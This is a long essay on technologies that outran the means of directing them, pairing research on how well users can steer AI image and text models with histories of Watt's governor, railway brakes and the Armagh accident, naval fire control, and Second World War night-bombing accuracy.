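# Technologies more powerful than the means of directing them, and whether AI is one

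## What it means for capability to exceed control

In 1898, naval guns could fire farther than their crews could reliably aim them. The 12-inch guns of the American battleship *Iowa* could throw an 870-pound shell about 12,000 yards, or nearly seven miles, according to the online naval gun reference NavWeaps. At the battle of Manila Bay that May, American ships with smaller guns fired 5,859 shells at a mostly anchored Spanish squadron from 5,000 yards, closing to 2,000. About 170 hit, according to Cox (2018) in *120th Anniversary of Spanish-American War*.

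Engines, weapons and computers have at times been able to do a great deal before anyone could reliably aim, correct or stop them, and the same may be true of AI systems. Comparing these cases requires a few defined terms. The *operator* is the person or organisation that puts a machine or AI system to work and is answerable for what it does. A system's *capability* is the most it can do under the best available direction, so an ordinary operator may get much less from it.

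Control has four functions: specifying what the operator wants, observing what happens, correcting the system while it runs, and stopping it. A gun crew specifies by setting the barrel's elevation and bearing, observes where the shell falls, and corrects the setting for the next shot, but it cannot correct or stop a shell already in the air. Someone using a chatbot specifies with a prompt, observes by reading the reply, corrects with another message, and stops by closing the window. The functions depend on one another, since an operator who cannot see an error cannot correct it. They can also fail separately. A driver whose brakes have failed may still see where the car is heading.

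### The two gaps

For AI models there is a precise way to separate ability from control. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, wanted to measure how well a person with a particular goal can guide a model to it, apart from how good the model's output can be. In slightly simplified notation, their decomposition is:

R(X) − r(h(m, r)) = [R(X) − R(S)] + [R(S) − r(h(m, r))]

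X is the set of all conceivable outputs of some kind, such as all possible pictures. The model is m, and S is the part of X that m can produce. The reward function r represents the user's purpose by scoring every output on how well it would serve that user. A lecturer looking for clip art and a couple looking for a wedding invitation have different reward functions. R(X) is the highest reward available anywhere in X, and R(S) is the highest available within S. The output that a person with purpose r ends up with after using m is h(m, r), and its reward is r(h(m, r)).

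The left side is the difference between the best conceivable result and the result obtained. The first bracket on the right is the *producibility gap*, the difference between the best conceivable result and the best result the system can produce. The second is the *steerability gap*, the difference between the best result the system can produce and the result its user gets from it. The equation always holds because R(S) cancels, so the size of either gap for a given model and group of users can only be found by measurement.

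A worked example with invented scores:

| | Earlier model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable score | 100 | 100 |
| Best score the model can reach | 95 | 99 |
| Score the user gets | 60 | 62 |
| Producibility gap | 5 | 1 |
| Steerability gap | 35 | 37 |

The user of the stronger model gets a result two points better, but the ceiling rose by four points, so the steerability gap grew by two. The gap widens whenever the ceiling rises by more than the user's result does. People can therefore get more out of a new model than the old one even if control has not kept up, and a widening gap does not show that anyone is worse off.

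A small steerability gap is not worth having if the model loses too much capability to achieve it. A model that could make only one picture would be perfectly steerable but nearly useless. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder form of this tradeoff by restricting an image model to a few random seeds, the starting numbers that make two pictures from the same prompt differ. People could steer the restricted model closer to a target, but it could no longer match pictures from other sources as closely. This tradeoff can sometimes be avoided. In the same study, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 was no harder to steer than its less sophisticated predecessor, DALL-E 2.

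The term h(m, r) depends on both the user's skill and the model's behaviour, so a change in either will move it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to separate the two. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture, each making at least ten attempts with DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3. People with the newer model came closer. When the researchers replayed the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, 51% of the improvement appeared; the remaining 49% came from users writing differently for the newer model. Having another AI model rewrite the prompts automatically erased 58% of the improvement. If the 51% figure carried over to the example above, a user who kept to old habits with the stronger model would score about 61. But because the targets were photographs and designs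 from outside the models, the experiment doesn't show how much of the 51% came from a higher ceiling and how much from easier steering.

Real shortfalls can be larger than the invented one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what the patient should do. Three language models, given the full scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches or its own knowledge.

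This difference of some 60 points is only loosely a steerability gap, because the score measures the person's final answer, not the model's output. A relevant condition came up in between 65.7% and 73.2% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the loss happened before users had a relevant suggestion to work with. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out needed information, which is a failure of specifying. A larger loss came later, when users received a correct suggestion, often among wrong ones, but left it out of their answer, which is closer to a failure of observing. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions might recover some of the information users leave out.

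### What the formula omits

A shortfall of thirty-five points may mean a dull picture or a shell hitting a fishing village. The reward function reflects the user's preferences, so it counts harm to other people only as far as the user minds it. The decomposition also tracks the best result the system can produce, whereas the danger of misdirected power depends on the worst thing the system can do when someone steers it badly. Vafa and colleagues do point out that a model might be able to make everything people want and still, under imperfect steering, give them arbitrarily bad results. More capability can widen the range of possible results in both directions. If the stronger model in the example can delete a user's files, while the earlier one could only waste an afternoon, the two extra points are poor evidence that the change was for the better.

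A single score can also hide smaller damage. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and scored each text on four features: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated each request as an arrow from the original text's scores to the scores the user wanted, and each rewrite as another arrow from the same starting point. The mismatch between the two has two parts: *miscalibration*, which is too much or too little movement in the requested direction, and *side effects*, which are movement at right angles to it. If a user asks for a more formal text and gets one that is also twice as long, the added length is a side effect. In the best of the large models, the sideways movement was typically 0.718 times as long as the whole movement. Generating many rewrites and keeping the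 best one reduced the error, so the models could produce better rewrites than ordinary prompting was getting from them.

The decomposition also leaves out how a user arrives at a result. h(m, r) does not show how many attempts the user made or whether they could see the work in progress. Two systems may both have a steerability gap of 35 even though one shows its mistakes at once and halts on command and the other does neither, a difference most operators would want to know about.

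Control theory, the engineering mathematics of keeping systems on course, makes finer distinctions, which *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies to conversations with AI models. Each turn has a state (the text so far), an input (what the user writes next) and a measurement of the output. An outcome is *reachable* from a given starting text if some sequence of inputs leads to it. The model is *controllable* over a range of outcomes if every one of them is reachable from every starting text within the same number of turns. *Calibration* refers to whether the outcome matches the request. A model can be controllable but badly calibrated, in which case some wording produces the requested outcome but the obvious wording does not.

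Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models by asking for stories at a set level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. When a story missed the target, the next message gave both the level requested and the level produced. None of the models became fully controllable within five turns when the opening prompt had no examples, but two did when it had five. Even with the examples, replies often overshot the target. Correction went wrong even though specifying and observing were about as good as they could be, since the request was a number and a program scored every story.

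The evidence on whether larger models are easier to control is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they could produce more of the range of formality. Yet the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Chang and colleagues, who included much bigger models, found that neither size nor newness meaningfully reduced the total steering error. These results are compatible, because a model may gain range without gaining much accuracy. But both studies concern the style of short texts, in models released by 2025, so it would be rash to generalize from them.

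Neither framework has a term for stopping. This hardly matters for the systems in question, since an image model makes its picture and then stops. Stopping becomes an important part of control when a machine keeps acting while its operator is still deciding what to do.

### Incapacity, misuse and slow law

People often confuse the control gap with three other problems that need different remedies. The simplest is lack of ability. If a model cannot draw hands, no prompt will help, and the failure belongs to the producibility gap. The two problems look the same to users, who in both cases ask for something and do not get it. Telling them apart requires proof that the system could have produced what the user wanted. Vafa and colleagues ensured this by asking people to reproduce pictures that the same model had already made, and raters still found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

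Ill will is a separate problem. A forger who gets a flawless banknote out of an image model has excellent control of it, with a steerability gap near zero. Better steering makes this problem worse because it helps forgers as much as anyone else. The company that supplied the model may be unable to prevent the forgery, in which case the company's control falls short even though the forger's does not. Control always belongs to a particular party, so anyone who says a technology is "out of control" needs to specify who lacks control of it.

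Legislation can also lag behind technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Old rules stay in force after the technology they were written for has changed, and some new technologies have no rules at all. This often coincides with a control gap and is easily mistaken for one, but an operator may have complete command of a machine that no statute mentions. Marchant's examples of what traditional regulation leaves out include privacy and human enhancement, and a surveillance system that works exactly as its owner intends can still invade people's privacy. Conversely, a law against missing at 5,000 yards would not have stopped the gunners of 1898 from missing.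 Law can push operators to adopt an existing control or engineers to look for a new one, and it may affect how soon they do, but it does not ensure that the control works.

### Questions for comparing cases

For each technology, we can ask which of the four functions of control were missing, if any. We should also ask this about technologies whose makers worked out the controls first, because looking only at failures would turn up nothing but gaps.

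A good outcome can hide a lack of control. The American squadrons of 1898 won both of their main battles, and only a count of hits showed how poorly they had shot. The counts are rough. For the second battle, *Victory at Santiago, 3 July 1898* (Cox, 2018) gives a hit rate of under 3% for all shells, but also 42 hits from 1,200 heavy rounds, which is 3.5%. Where nobody counted, claims that control was lacking or adequate rest on anecdote.

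The gap between capability and control might narrow because of a new device, training, or a different division of work between the machine and its operator. It might also narrow because people use less of the capability, as when Vafa and colleagues reduced the number of seeds. That limits what the machine can do, and it should not count as an improvement in steering.

The time people take to learn to direct a new capability varies widely. The participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiment adapted to the model they were given within 25 minutes, while gunnery remained a major concern of the US Navy for a decade. Any such figure depends on the start and end dates chosen. The natural start is when the capability enters use, which is usually easy to date. The end is harder to date because the capability usually keeps improving, so operators may master a ten-year-old machine just as its successor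 exceeds their ability to direct it.

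## Steam engines and railways, 1788 to 1900

In the early 1780s James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton began selling steam engines that could turn machinery. Earlier steam engines had driven water pumps, which tolerate an uneven pace, but millstones and textile machines need a steady one. The load on an engine changes whenever a machine starts or stops, and someone adjusting the steam valve by hand would always react a little late.

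The remedy came from flour milling. Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so millwrights had built the lift-tenter, a device that pressed the stones together as the speed rose. In May 1788 Boulton saw one at the Albion Mill in London, which he and Watt were building to demonstrate their engine, and sent Watt a detailed description. The first Watt governor was on an engine by about the end of that year, as Mayr recounts in *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970).

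### How the governor holds a speed

Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins around an upright shaft. If half the looms in a mill stop, the engine has less to push against and speeds up. The balls spin faster and swing outwards. As they rise, they move a sleeve on the shaft, and a lever from the sleeve partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows until the steam matches the smaller load. When the load grows, the balls sink and the valve opens further.

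The governor on Watt's engine used feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to adjust the next action. The height of the governor's balls measured the engine's speed, and a valve corrected it. A Greek water clock of the third century BC had already used feedback, through a float valve. The attendant still chose the speed of Watt's engine and shut it down.

The engine does not return to exactly its old speed. The valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay raised, and they stay raised only if the engine runs slightly fast. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), gave the size of the error:

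final speed = V + (P − R)/F

V is the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance, and F the strength of the governor's response to each unit of excess speed. For example, suppose V is 60 turns a minute and P exceeds R by 20 units. With F at 10 the engine settles at 62 turns a minute, and with F at 40 it settles at 60.5. Maxwell thought such devices should be called moderators. He reserved "governor" for machines that keep adjusting until the normal speed returns, so Watt's governor did not meet his definition.

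The formula suggests that a builder who wants a steadier engine should make the governor respond more strongly. Up to a point this works.

### Why engines began to hunt

Engineers called a regular swing between too fast and too slow *hunting*. It arises because each part of the correction takes time. When the load drops, the engine speeds up and the balls start to move outwards. By the time the valve has reached the right position, the balls have momentum and carry it too far. The engine, now short of steam, slows past its normal speed, and the balls fall back and open the valve too wide. The engine settles if each overshoot is smaller than the last, but if each is larger, the governor makes the speed less steady than a fixed valve would.

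Maxwell described this happening to a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments. As the user adjusted it to strengthen the regulation, the machine corrected its speed more and more quickly, until the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

The usual explanation for the spread of hunting is that engines got better. Sotomayor, Mello and Braga (2006), in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, write that by the middle of the nineteenth century improvements in design had made governed engines less reliable. They also derive a condition that shows how this could happen. In simplified notation, an engine with a Watt governor is stable if

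b × I × η / m > 1

Here b is the friction that resists the movement of the governor's arms, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed, m is the mass of each ball, and η is the change in the engine's speed per unit of load. Three changes that are improvements on their own each bring the engine closer to hunting: reducing the governor's friction (a smaller b), using heavier balls that can move a heavier valve (a larger m), and making the engine hold its speed more closely (a smaller η).

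Higher engine speed can also reduce stability, though less directly, by allowing a lighter flywheel. In this model, running faster raises η, which helps stability if nothing else changes. But if an engine runs twice as fast with the same torque, a flywheel with a quarter of the inertia stores the same energy. With that flywheel and the same arm angle and valve response, η doubles while I falls to a quarter, so the left side of the condition is halved.

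The historical evidence for these causes is weaker than the mathematical case. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, attributes hunting to friction in the mechanism, which seems to contradict the claim that engines hunted because friction fell. The two accounts concern different kinds of friction. Resistance that grows with speed, as in oil, damps oscillations by removing their energy. Dry friction makes a governor stick until the speed error is large enough to free it, and the governor then moves too far. Reducing friction could therefore stop hunting in one engine and cause it in another. Bissell does not mention heavier balls or faster engines as causes, and the case for those rests mainly on the equations. Nobody seems to have counted how many engines hunted.

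### The conditions for stability

Maxwell asked how a small disturbance to a steadily running machine changes over time. He showed that the disturbance is a sum of parts, each of which grows, shrinks, swings more and more widely, or swings less and less. Each part varies with time t as e^(nt), where n is a root of an equation built from the machine's masses, frictions and forces. If n is a complex number a + bi, the value of a sets how fast the swings grow or shrink, and b sets their frequency. The machine is stable only if every real root, and the real part of every complex root, is negative.

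For Jenkin's governor the equation was a cubic, and Maxwell's condition for stability was

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M and B are the inertias of the machine and of the governor's moving part, Y is the resistance to that part's movement, and G is the strength of the brake it operates. If a stronger brake violates the condition, more resistance can restore it. Maxwell therefore recommended hanging the governor's weight in a thick liquid. He also remarked that inventors naturally focused on how a machine was designed to act, and so overlooked the motions that made it unstable.

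Ivan Vyshnegradsky, an engineer in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, published an analysis of the ordinary steam engine and governor in 1876. By choosing a convenient unit of time he reduced it to an equation with two adjustable numbers:

φ³ + xφ² + yφ + 1 = 0

The unknown φ has the same role as Maxwell's n. Åström's physical model in *Governors and Stability Theory* shows what the other letters represent. The letter x is the friction in the governor relative to the mass of its balls, and y is the strength of the pull that returns the balls to their resting angle. Both are measured against the strength of the whole loop, from a change in engine speed through the balls and valve back to the engine. If the loop becomes twice as strong and nothing else changes, the product xy halves.

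The engine is stable only if x and y are positive and xy is greater than 1. To see why, note that the left side of the equation equals 1 when φ is 0 and is negative when φ is a large negative number. It must therefore have a negative root, which we can call −a. The cubic then factors as

(φ + a)(φ² + bφ + c)

Multiplying out and matching the terms gives x = a + b, y = ab + c and ac = 1, so c is positive as well. Substituting these gives

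xy − 1 = b(ax + c)

When x is positive, the bracket is positive too, and b has the same sign as xy − 1. The quadratic factor describes the swing, which dies away if b is positive and grows if b is negative.

With y fixed at 1, the results are:

| x | xy | Roots (rounded) | Size of each swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1.75 and −0.12 ± 0.74i | 0.36 times |
| 1 | 1 | −1 and ±i | the same |
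| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.77 and 0.19 ± 1.12i | 2.9 times |

Reducing x from 2 to 0.4 corresponds to cutting the governor's friction to a fifth, or making its balls five times as heavy. At x = 2, the engine settles after a few swings. At x = 0.4, a swing of one turn a minute would grow past 20 turns a minute within three cycles if the equation still held. In practice, the swings stop growing when the governor reaches the limits of its travel, and the engine keeps lurching as the governor moves from one limit to the other.

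### How far practice ran ahead of theory

Boulton and Watt did not patent the governor. They tried to keep it secret, even asking their first customers to hide it, but a competitor copied it in 1793. By Bissell's account, it spread throughout England over the next ten years.

The usual figure for the number of governors in 1868, the year of Maxwell's paper, is 75,000. The University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* lecture gives "more than 75,000" in England, and Åström gives the same number without naming a country. Neither cites a source, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude. By comparison, just over 2,000 steam engines had been built in England by 1800, fewer than 500 of them Watt's, according to a University of Houston talk.

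The astronomer George Airy had shown in 1840 that a feedback device could become unstable, but he was studying a mechanism that kept a telescope pointed at a star. Maxwell's paper came eighty years after the first Watt governor, and Vyshnegradsky's treatment of the ordinary engine came eight years after that. For a governor that combined two existing designs, Maxwell obtained a fifth-degree equation that he could not fully solve, though he noted that someone had already built the machine and put it to use. Edward Routh, a Cambridge mathematician, found the general rule for stability in work that won a prize in 1877. The mathematician Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent rule in Zurich in the 1890s, after the engineer Aurel Stodola brought him the problem of a water turbine that required a seventh-degree equation to model realistically.

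The results reached engine builders slowly. The historian Stuart Bennett, whom Åström quotes, judged that ordinary engineers remained unaware of the theory for many years. Cambridge seems to have taught it, and the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution* cites a question from an 1897 engineering examination. But according to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, few people noticed Maxwell's paper until 1948, when Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication.

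By 1900 engine builders could buy effective governors for many purposes, including spring-loaded ones that were smaller and ran faster, although few of the people who designed them analysed how they moved. Some owners wanted better control still. According to the editor's note to Lumb's *A Treatise on Working the Steam Engine Economically*, a booklet from about 1900, owners added one make of supplementary governor to hundreds of existing engines, particularly in textile mills, where variations in speed did the most harm. Engineers could therefore control engines without the missing theory, but they had to find out by trial which intended improvements would make control worse.

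### Stopping a train

Poor control was more dangerous in a locomotive than in a stationary engine, because a train that cannot stop may kill its passengers, while a mill engine whose speed keeps rising and falling may spoil cloth. By the 1870s British expresses were running at 50 miles an hour or more, and many still relied on hand brakes. The driver or fireman screwed down a brake on the tender, which carried the coal and water, and whistled for the guards to do the same in their vans. The carriages between had no brakes in use, so most of the train's weight pushed on the few vehicles that were braking.

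With a *continuous brake*, the driver can brake vehicles throughout the train from the engine. In June 1875 the Royal Commission on Railway Accidents compared several types near Newark. A train with American inventor George Westinghouse's automatic air brake stopped from 52 miles an hour in 913 feet. Clark's hydraulic brake took 1,233 feet from the same speed. Smith's vacuum brake took 1,477 feet from 49½ miles an hour, equivalent to about 1,630 feet from 52. These differences are large enough to be meaningful even though the trains differed in weight.

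A rough calculation shows how much worse hand brakes would be. For a given rate of slowing, stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice that rate. If brakes as powerful as Westinghouse's acted on only a quarter of a train's weight, the train would slow a quarter as fast and need four times the distance, about 3,650 feet, or 0.7 miles. If the guards took ten seconds to hear the whistle and wind on their brakes, the train would travel another 760 feet first. Even without that delay, it could stop within 913 feet only from 26 miles an hour or less. A company could have kept to that distance by halving its trains' speed, but speed was what it was selling.

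Even this estimate is too favorable to the fast train, because brakes grip less at high speed. In 1878 Captain Douglas Galton, working with Westinghouse, measured the friction of iron brake blocks on moving wheels. It fell from about 0.33 of the pressing force when the wheels were barely turning to about 0.07 at 60 miles an hour. Galton also found that a wheel that locked and slid along the rail slowed the train less than one that kept turning. Extra force therefore helped at high speed but did harm near the end of a stop, when the stronger grip could lock the wheels.

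### A brake that fails safe

Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, sent compressed air from the engine down a pipe to push the brakes on. If the pipe broke, the driver had no brake. His automatic version of 1872 applies the brakes when the pressure falls. A pump on the engine fills a pipe running the length of the train and, through it, a small reservoir under each vehicle. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The fall in pressure moves a valve on each vehicle, which admits air from the reservoir to the brake cylinder and presses the blocks against the wheels. Refilling the pipe releases the brakes.

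If a coupling breaks, the brake pipe separates, the air escapes, and the brakes come on in both halves of the train. Stopping no longer depends on a signal getting through, because losing the signal applies the brakes. But a leaking hose can also stop an otherwise sound train.

Smith's vacuum brake was continuous but not automatic. The driver applied it by sucking air out of the pipe, so it worked only while the pipe was intact. Twenty-four people died near Penistone in Yorkshire in July 1884 when an engine's axle broke and the train separated, leaving the carriages without a working vacuum brake.

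### Armagh and the law of 1889

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with about 940 people aboard. The train had Smith's vacuum brake. Its engine stalled on a steep climb, and the staff decided to divide the train and take the front part over the summit first. Uncoupling the carriages opened the brake pipe, leaving the rear ten vehicles on the hill with only a hand brake in the last van and some stones under the wheels to hold them.

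When the engine restarted, the front part of the train rolled back slightly and bumped the rear part, which broke free. The rear part ran more than a mile downhill and struck the next train from Armagh. The company's rules allowed that train to leave after a set interval, without confirmation that the line ahead was clear. About 80 people died, many of them children.

An automatic brake would have engaged on the rear carriages as soon as the staff disconnected the brake pipe. A more powerful engine, a decision to wait for help, or a signalling rule that kept the second train off the hill might also have prevented the deaths.

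Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act on 30 August, 79 days after the accident. It empowered the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety, to order companies to make three changes on passenger lines: prevent two trains from being in the same section of track at once, link points and signals so that they could not conflict, and fit continuous brakes that applied themselves if the train broke apart.

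### Knowledge or cost

The sociologist James Beniger later called the nineteenth century's difficulty in managing steam-driven speed a "crisis of control". Lack of knowledge was only part of the difficulty with brakes. In the early 1870s a railway manager could reasonably be unsure which system would prove reliable. Galton's measurements came only in 1878, but the Newark results dated from 1875. In 1877 the Board of Trade asked companies for brakes that would act automatically in an accident, and from 1878 the law required companies to report on the brakes they used. The Penistone accident then showed that a non-automatic brake could fail when a train came apart. The Board had no power to compel companies to fit automatic brakes until 1889.

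The companies had reasons to delay fitting automatic brakes. They would have to install and maintain equipment on every carriage, and a company that chose a different system from its neighbours could not easily run its carriages in their trains. Some managers also feared that a more complicated brake would break down more often. These were real objections, but most concerned money and coordination. The Act let companies raise loans to pay for the work, which suggests that Parliament understood what had held them back.

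Goods trains are better evidence that cost was the whole explanation than the speed of the legislation is. The Act's brake requirement applied to passenger trains, and British railways kept running many goods trains without continuous brakes well into the twentieth century, decades after the automatic brake was invented. The speed of the legislation does not prove the point, because a terrible accident can push through a measure that managers still have technical reasons to doubt.

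## Long-range guns, bombers and missiles, 1898 to the 1980s

In the 1890s, naval guns could fire farther than anyone could aim them at sea. Railway companies in the 1880s, by contrast, could buy a brake that worked but often chose not to.

American ships fired 5,859 shells at Manila Bay in 1898, and few of them hit, though counts differ. Lieutenant John Ellicott examined the Spanish wrecks and listed 141 hits, or 2.4%, in *Effect of the Gun-Fire of the United States Vessels*. The three most damaged ships lay partly under water, and he thought he had found no more than half of the hits on them. Doubling the count for those three gives 253 hits, or 4.3%. Cox's figure is about 170, or 2.9%. A newspaper summary of a magazine article, *American Gunnery* (1909), puts the misses at 90%, but that would mean nearly 600 hits, far more than anyone found.

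According to the same summary, 98% of shots at Santiago missed, at an average range of 2,800 yards on a clear day with a smooth sea. That is consistent with Cox's figure of under 3% hits for all shells. By any count of hits on the wrecks, at least 95% of shells missed in both battles.

### Aiming from a rolling ship

A ship's gun swings up and down as the ship rolls. Suppose a ship rolls five degrees to each side and back every twelve seconds, and the target is a hull 30 feet high at 2,000 yards. The hull spans less than a third of a degree, so near the middle of the roll the gun swings past it in about a tenth of a second. A gunner who waits to see the target in his sights fires too late. Gunners therefore tried to fire at the end of the roll, when the ship was briefly still, but they had to guess where each roll would end.

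In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the British cruiser *Scylla* had his gunners turn the elevating wheel continuously, so that the sights stayed on the target as the ship rolled. *Scylla*'s score in the annual gunnery practice rose sixfold in 1899, according to *Fire Control Part 1* (2017) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Scott also gave his men telescopic sights and built devices for practising aiming and loading without ammunition.

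This method, *continuous aim*, worked only for guns light enough to move as fast as the ship rolled, up to a calibre of about 9.2 inches. British practice results fit that limit. The Mediterranean Fleet hit the target with half its shots in 1902, after thirteen years of hitting with about a third, according to The Spectator's *The Shooting of the Mediterranean Fleet*. But its 12-inch guns, the main armament of its best battleships, improved only from 0.39 to 0.40 hits per gun per minute the following year, The Spectator (1903) reported.

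Scott developed the *director* for heavy guns. It was a master sight high on the ship, and its crew, clear of the smoke, sent the aim to all the guns and fired them together at the right moment of the ship's roll.

### Predicting where the target will be

A gunner who keeps the sights on a ship can still miss if he has the wrong range. Shells fall more steeply at long range, which leaves less room for error in the range. The table shows this for an American 6-inch gun of the early 1900s and a target 30 feet high. The middle column gives the *danger space*, the width of the band of ranges within which a shell still hits.

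| Range (yards) | Danger space (yards) | 10% of the range (yards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 982 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 414 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 228 | 300 |
| 5,000 | 90 | 500 |
| 7,000 | 45 | 700 |

At the time, makers of rangefinders small enough for a warship promised an accuracy of about 10%, which stopped being good enough somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 yards. Later rangefinders with a longer base between their two lenses were more accurate, but they measured where the target was, not where it would be when the shell landed. A ship at 20 knots travels about 170 yards in fifteen seconds, roughly the length of a battleship.

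The gunner therefore needed the *range rate*, the speed at which the distance was changing:

range rate = Vₜ cos b − Vₛ cos a

Vₛ is the firing ship's speed and a is the angle between its course and the line to the target. Vₜ is the target's speed, and b is the angle between its course and the same line continued beyond it. The Dumaresq, a dial with sliding bars, was named after the British naval officer who invented it in 1902. It calculated the rate mechanically once someone had estimated the enemy's course and speed. An operator then set the Vickers clock so that its hand moved round a scale of ranges at that rate.

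The clock showed the wrong range if the range rate changed, which could happen even when both ships held their courses. Suppose two ships pass in opposite directions at 20 knots each, 8,000 yards apart. At the closest point the range rate is zero, so a clock set then stays at 8,000 yards. A minute later the ships have moved 1,351 yards relative to each other, and the range is √(8,000² + 1,351²), or 8,113 yards. The error of 113 yards is more than twice the 6-inch gun's danger space at 7,000 yards.

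Arthur Pollen, who managed a company that made typesetting machines, became interested in the problem after watching gunnery practice off Malta in 1900. His Argo Clock recalculated the rates continuously as the ships moved. Frederic Dreyer, a naval officer, had a simpler method. He plotted successive ranges against time and took the slope of the line as the range rate, because he expected large, rapid changes in the rate to be uncommon in battle. His Dreyer Table combined the plot with a Dumaresq and a clock.

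Feedback came from spotting, in which an observer high on a mast watched the splashes and corrected the next salvo. The distance of a splash was hard to judge. To an observer 100 feet up, a splash that appears level with the top of a 10-foot target 6,000 yards away is almost 670 yards beyond it. Firing all the guns together helped, because some splashes in front of the target and some behind it meant the range was about right.

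### Resistance, and the test at Jutland

Navies were slow to accept several of these methods. In 1892 the American lieutenant Bradley Fiske tried a telescopic sight on the gunboat *Yorktown*. The first shots fell about 400 yards short, which Fiske blamed on a faulty adjustment, and his captain reported that the device was useless. Fiske got another chance that September and hit a 12-foot target with three of four shots.

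William Sims, another American lieutenant, learned continuous aim from Scott on the China station in 1901. He estimated that ships using it shot ten times as well as American ones. The Navy Department replied that the method was impossible. According to the historian Elting Morison, officials had tested it on dry land, where men had to move the gun's full weight. At sea a balanced gun tends to stay level while the ship rolls around it, so keeping it on target takes much less effort.

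President Theodore Roosevelt then ordered a trial, which *American Gunnery* describes. Five battleships fired at an old lightship for five minutes from 2,800 yards and hit it with two of more than 200 shots. They hit a canvas target 1,600 yards away with 15% of their shots. Roosevelt put Sims in charge of target practice.

Some of the opposition was reasonable. *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing* records that critics dismissed the new practice firing as "trick shooting" because the ships fired at a stationary target from 1,600 yards or less, along a line of buoys. A crew could do well in this exercise without ever having to find a changing range.

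Pollen's difficulties also had causes besides official neglect. His equipment was complex and expensive, he promised results that needed years of further work, and he made enemies at the Admiralty. According to Naval Gazing's *Rangekeeping Part 2* (2019), an experienced officer with a Dreyer Table could usually match Pollen's equipment in tests. The Admiralty let its agreement with him lapse in 1912. Scott's director had a clearer advantage. In a 1912 trial, the battleship *Thunderer*, which had a director, scored about six times as many hits as its sister ship *Orion*, which did not. Even so, only eight British battleships had directors when war began in 1914.

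At Jutland, on 31 May 1916, the British fired about 4,500 heavy shells and scored a little over 120 hits, or 2.7%. The Germans fired about 3,600 and scored about as many hits, or 3.4%. The figures are from John Campbell's reconstruction of the battle. These rates look no better than those of 1898, but aiming had improved a great deal, and navies had used the improvement to fight from farther away. At Manila the Americans had fired from 5,000 yards or less, and two of the seven Spanish ships in action were moored. Much of the firing at Jutland was from beyond 10,000 yards, through haze and smoke, at ships moving at around 20 knots.

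Training mattered as well as equipment. By Campbell's count, the two British battlecruiser squadrons that had little room for practice near their base hit with about 1.4% of their shells, while a third squadron, fresh from gunnery exercises, hit with about 4.3%. Visibility also differed, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Only a handful of ships carried Pollen's clocks, too few for the battle to settle his argument with Dreyer. By the Second World War, navies had mostly adopted systems of Pollen's type.

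### What the night bombers were hitting

Naval gunners could at least see the splashes from their shells. British bomber crews in 1940 flew mainly at night, because German fighters shot down too many of them by day. They navigated by landmarks, radio bearings and the stars, and by calculating their position from their speed and heading. Their commanders relied mostly on the crews' own reports to learn what they had hit.

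On 16 December 1940 the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command sent 134 aircraft to Mannheim. Crews of 102 claimed to have attacked it and reported the town centre in flames. Photographs taken five days later showed that the damage was widely scattered. Crews of another 196 aircraft claimed to have bombed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, but photographs taken on 24 December showed no major damage to either plant and few craters nearby.

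Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted a more systematic check. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant, examined 633 photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July. He worked out where each one showed the aircraft to be and compared this with the target the crew had reported attacking. The share of these aircraft that had come within five miles was as follows:

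| Targets or conditions | Aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers 79 square miles. The table also leaves out the third of the aircraft whose crews did not claim to have attacked. Counting them, only about twenty of every hundred aircraft that set out came within five miles of the target.

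Senior officers objected that the weather had been poor and that squadrons gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, believed that squadrons gave them to their best crews, which would mean the true results were worse. Nearly half of the photographs were not taken when the bombs were released, so individual cases were uncertain. But Butt claimed only that the broad picture was right, and the photographs of Mannheim and Gelsenkirchen supported him.

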